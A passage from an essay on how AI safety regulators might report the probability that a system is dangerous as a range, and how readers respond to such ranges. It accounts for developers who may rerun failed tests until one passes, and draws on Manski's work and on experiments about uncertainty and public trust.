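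Manski answers the first objection with medical surveys, which suggest that at most 7% of people ever have the anxiety disorder that includes a clinical intolerance of uncertainty. This shows that most people can tolerate uncertainty, but not that they will use a range well. His better argument is that people who treat an assumption as certain have no reason to seek information about it. A board that reads only "2.3%" has no reason to ask for the developer's run log, because the figure is based on the assumption that the log contains nothing surprising.

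Manski accepts that some rules need a single number. For example, the US government needs one population figure per state to allocate seats in the House of Representatives, even though the figures are known to contain errors. A licensing rule might also need one number. For Congress, Manski proposes publishing the range and using a fixed convention to pick a point inside it. For AI systems, the convention could be to use the upper end, provided the regulator announces it before developers submit their evidence.

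An adviser may still prefer to choose a single probability. In a paper in SIPTA's *Proceedings of the Tenth International Symposium on Imprecise Probability* (2017), Dionissi Aliprantis considers a school counsellor whose records are too poor to show how likely a student is to graduate from a selective college. The counsellor can give the student a range, or settle on one probability after consulting colleagues and the research literature. In Aliprantis's model, people exchange conclusions without the data behind them. They often reach a consensus, but they can split into groups that keep disagreeing, even when they all start from the same data.

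The same can happen between institutions. A developer who reports 2.3% and a critic who reports 10.5% may agree about everything except who retries. Manski calls such pairs "dueling certitudes". Reporting a range with its assumptions would let both sides see what they disagree about.

A board also needs those assumptions when it receives several ranges, because the numbers alone don't show how to combine them. Manski (2026) gives an example in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, in which data from three doctors put a patient's chance of survival at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. If the chance is the same whichever doctor treats the patient, and all three ranges are right, it must lie where they overlap, between 50% and 60%. But if only one of the ranges is right and nobody knows which, the chance could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

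### Whether ranges cost trust

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 participants. In the first, everyone read a short text containing a figure, such as an estimate that the UK had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

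The table combines the four experiments and compares each addition with the figure alone. Differences are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Effect on | Range around the figure | Statement that it could be higher or lower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

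Van der Bles and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but did not significantly affect trust in it or in the statisticians.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and did not significantly affect trust in the source. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the figure by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12 points.

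Ranges may do so little harm partly because readers barely notice them. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, the change made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, adding "range between 439 and 698" to an estimate of 555 deaths a day did not make the estimate seem any more uncertain. An overseer therefore can't assume that readers will react differently to a range of 2.2% to 4.0% than to one of 2.2% to 10.5%, even though the difference can change a cautious regulator's decision.

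Average effects can also hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

The trust experiments only partly apply to overseers, because they concerned statistical error rather than evidence chosen by an interested party. Most of the ranges also surrounded a central estimate, and when van der Bles and colleagues left that estimate out in one experiment, trust in the numbers fell. A posterior range has no central estimate, and adding the midpoint to reassure readers would give them a false one. An overseer can instead give the figure that assumes honest reporting, if they state that assumption clearly.

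### Readers who find their own number in a range

Readers tend to supply a best estimate when the writer doesn't. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies in which people differed widely in how likely they thought the values inside a range were. This was as true of ranges of probabilities as of other quantities. Someone who always picks the midpoint would read the COVID-19 range as 22%, when the best estimate was 17%.

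Other readers give more weight to the end of the range they prefer. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found that people's motivations and worldviews affected which values they thought likely. Numeracy and reasoning ability did not explain the effect, but it was weaker when the correct interpretation was clear. Writers can make the interpretation of a posterior range clear by stating that no value inside it is the best estimate.

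That sentence won't stop people from quoting selectively. A developer can truthfully say "as low as 2.2%" and an opponent "as high as 10.5%". According to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, decision-makers may exaggerate their confidence to win a political debate, or their hesitancy to avoid responsibility, and either motive could lead them to quote selectively. Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic dropped parts of its ranges without any such motive.

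Ranges can appeal to decision-makers, though. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, showed participants mock intelligence reports. In one study, participants found a range more useful when the probability was higher and a single figure more useful when it was lower. Many AI risk estimates are low, so their readers may well ask for one number. Participants who judged forecasts in hindsight tended to blame forecasters less, and find them more credible, if the forecast had been a range. This gives evaluators a selfish reason to report wide ranges, so a board should ask them to justify each end of the range.

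### A report in four lines

In the running example, the regulator could report:

- If the developer ran the test once and would have reported either result, the probability that the system is dangerous is 2.3%.
- Because the regulator does not know which developers rerun failed tests, the probability could be anywhere from 2.2% to 10.5%, and no value in this range is a best estimate.
- These figures assume that 10% of such systems are dangerous, that 20% of dangerous systems and 95% of safe ones pass a single run, and that developers either stop after one run or retry until they pass. The low end applies if only developers of safe systems retry, and the high end if only developers of dangerous ones do.
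- A complete run log showing a pass on the first run would narrow the range most, to 2.3%.

The log could also raise the probability of danger. If it showed one failure followed by a pass, the probability would be about 27%, assuming that developers of safe and dangerous systems are equally likely to retry. This is far above the range, which describes only what the regulator can conclude from the pass alone. Later evidence can move the probability outside it. A regulator that expects readers to treat 10.5% as a guaranteed maximum should add this warning.

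If the regulator published only a verdict, it would have to say "safe" if it trusted the 2.3%, or "not shown to be safe" if it used the upper end. Two regulators who agreed about the evidence could therefore publish different verdicts. The four lines let readers apply their own thresholds. A company willing to accept 15% in a closed trial can go ahead, and anyone with a threshold of 5% knows to ask for the log.

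A verdict is shorter than a report that gives a range, and harder to quote misleadingly. The regulator can make the longer report harder to misquote by putting each number in the same sentence as its condition. A developer who wants to advertise "2.3%" then has to cut the words "if the developer ran the test once". If the law requires a verdict, the regulator can add one with its reason, such as "Not approved, because the upper end of the range is above 5%." A developer who objects can then dispute the threshold, the use of the upper end or the assumption about retries, and can address the assumption about retries by producing the log.
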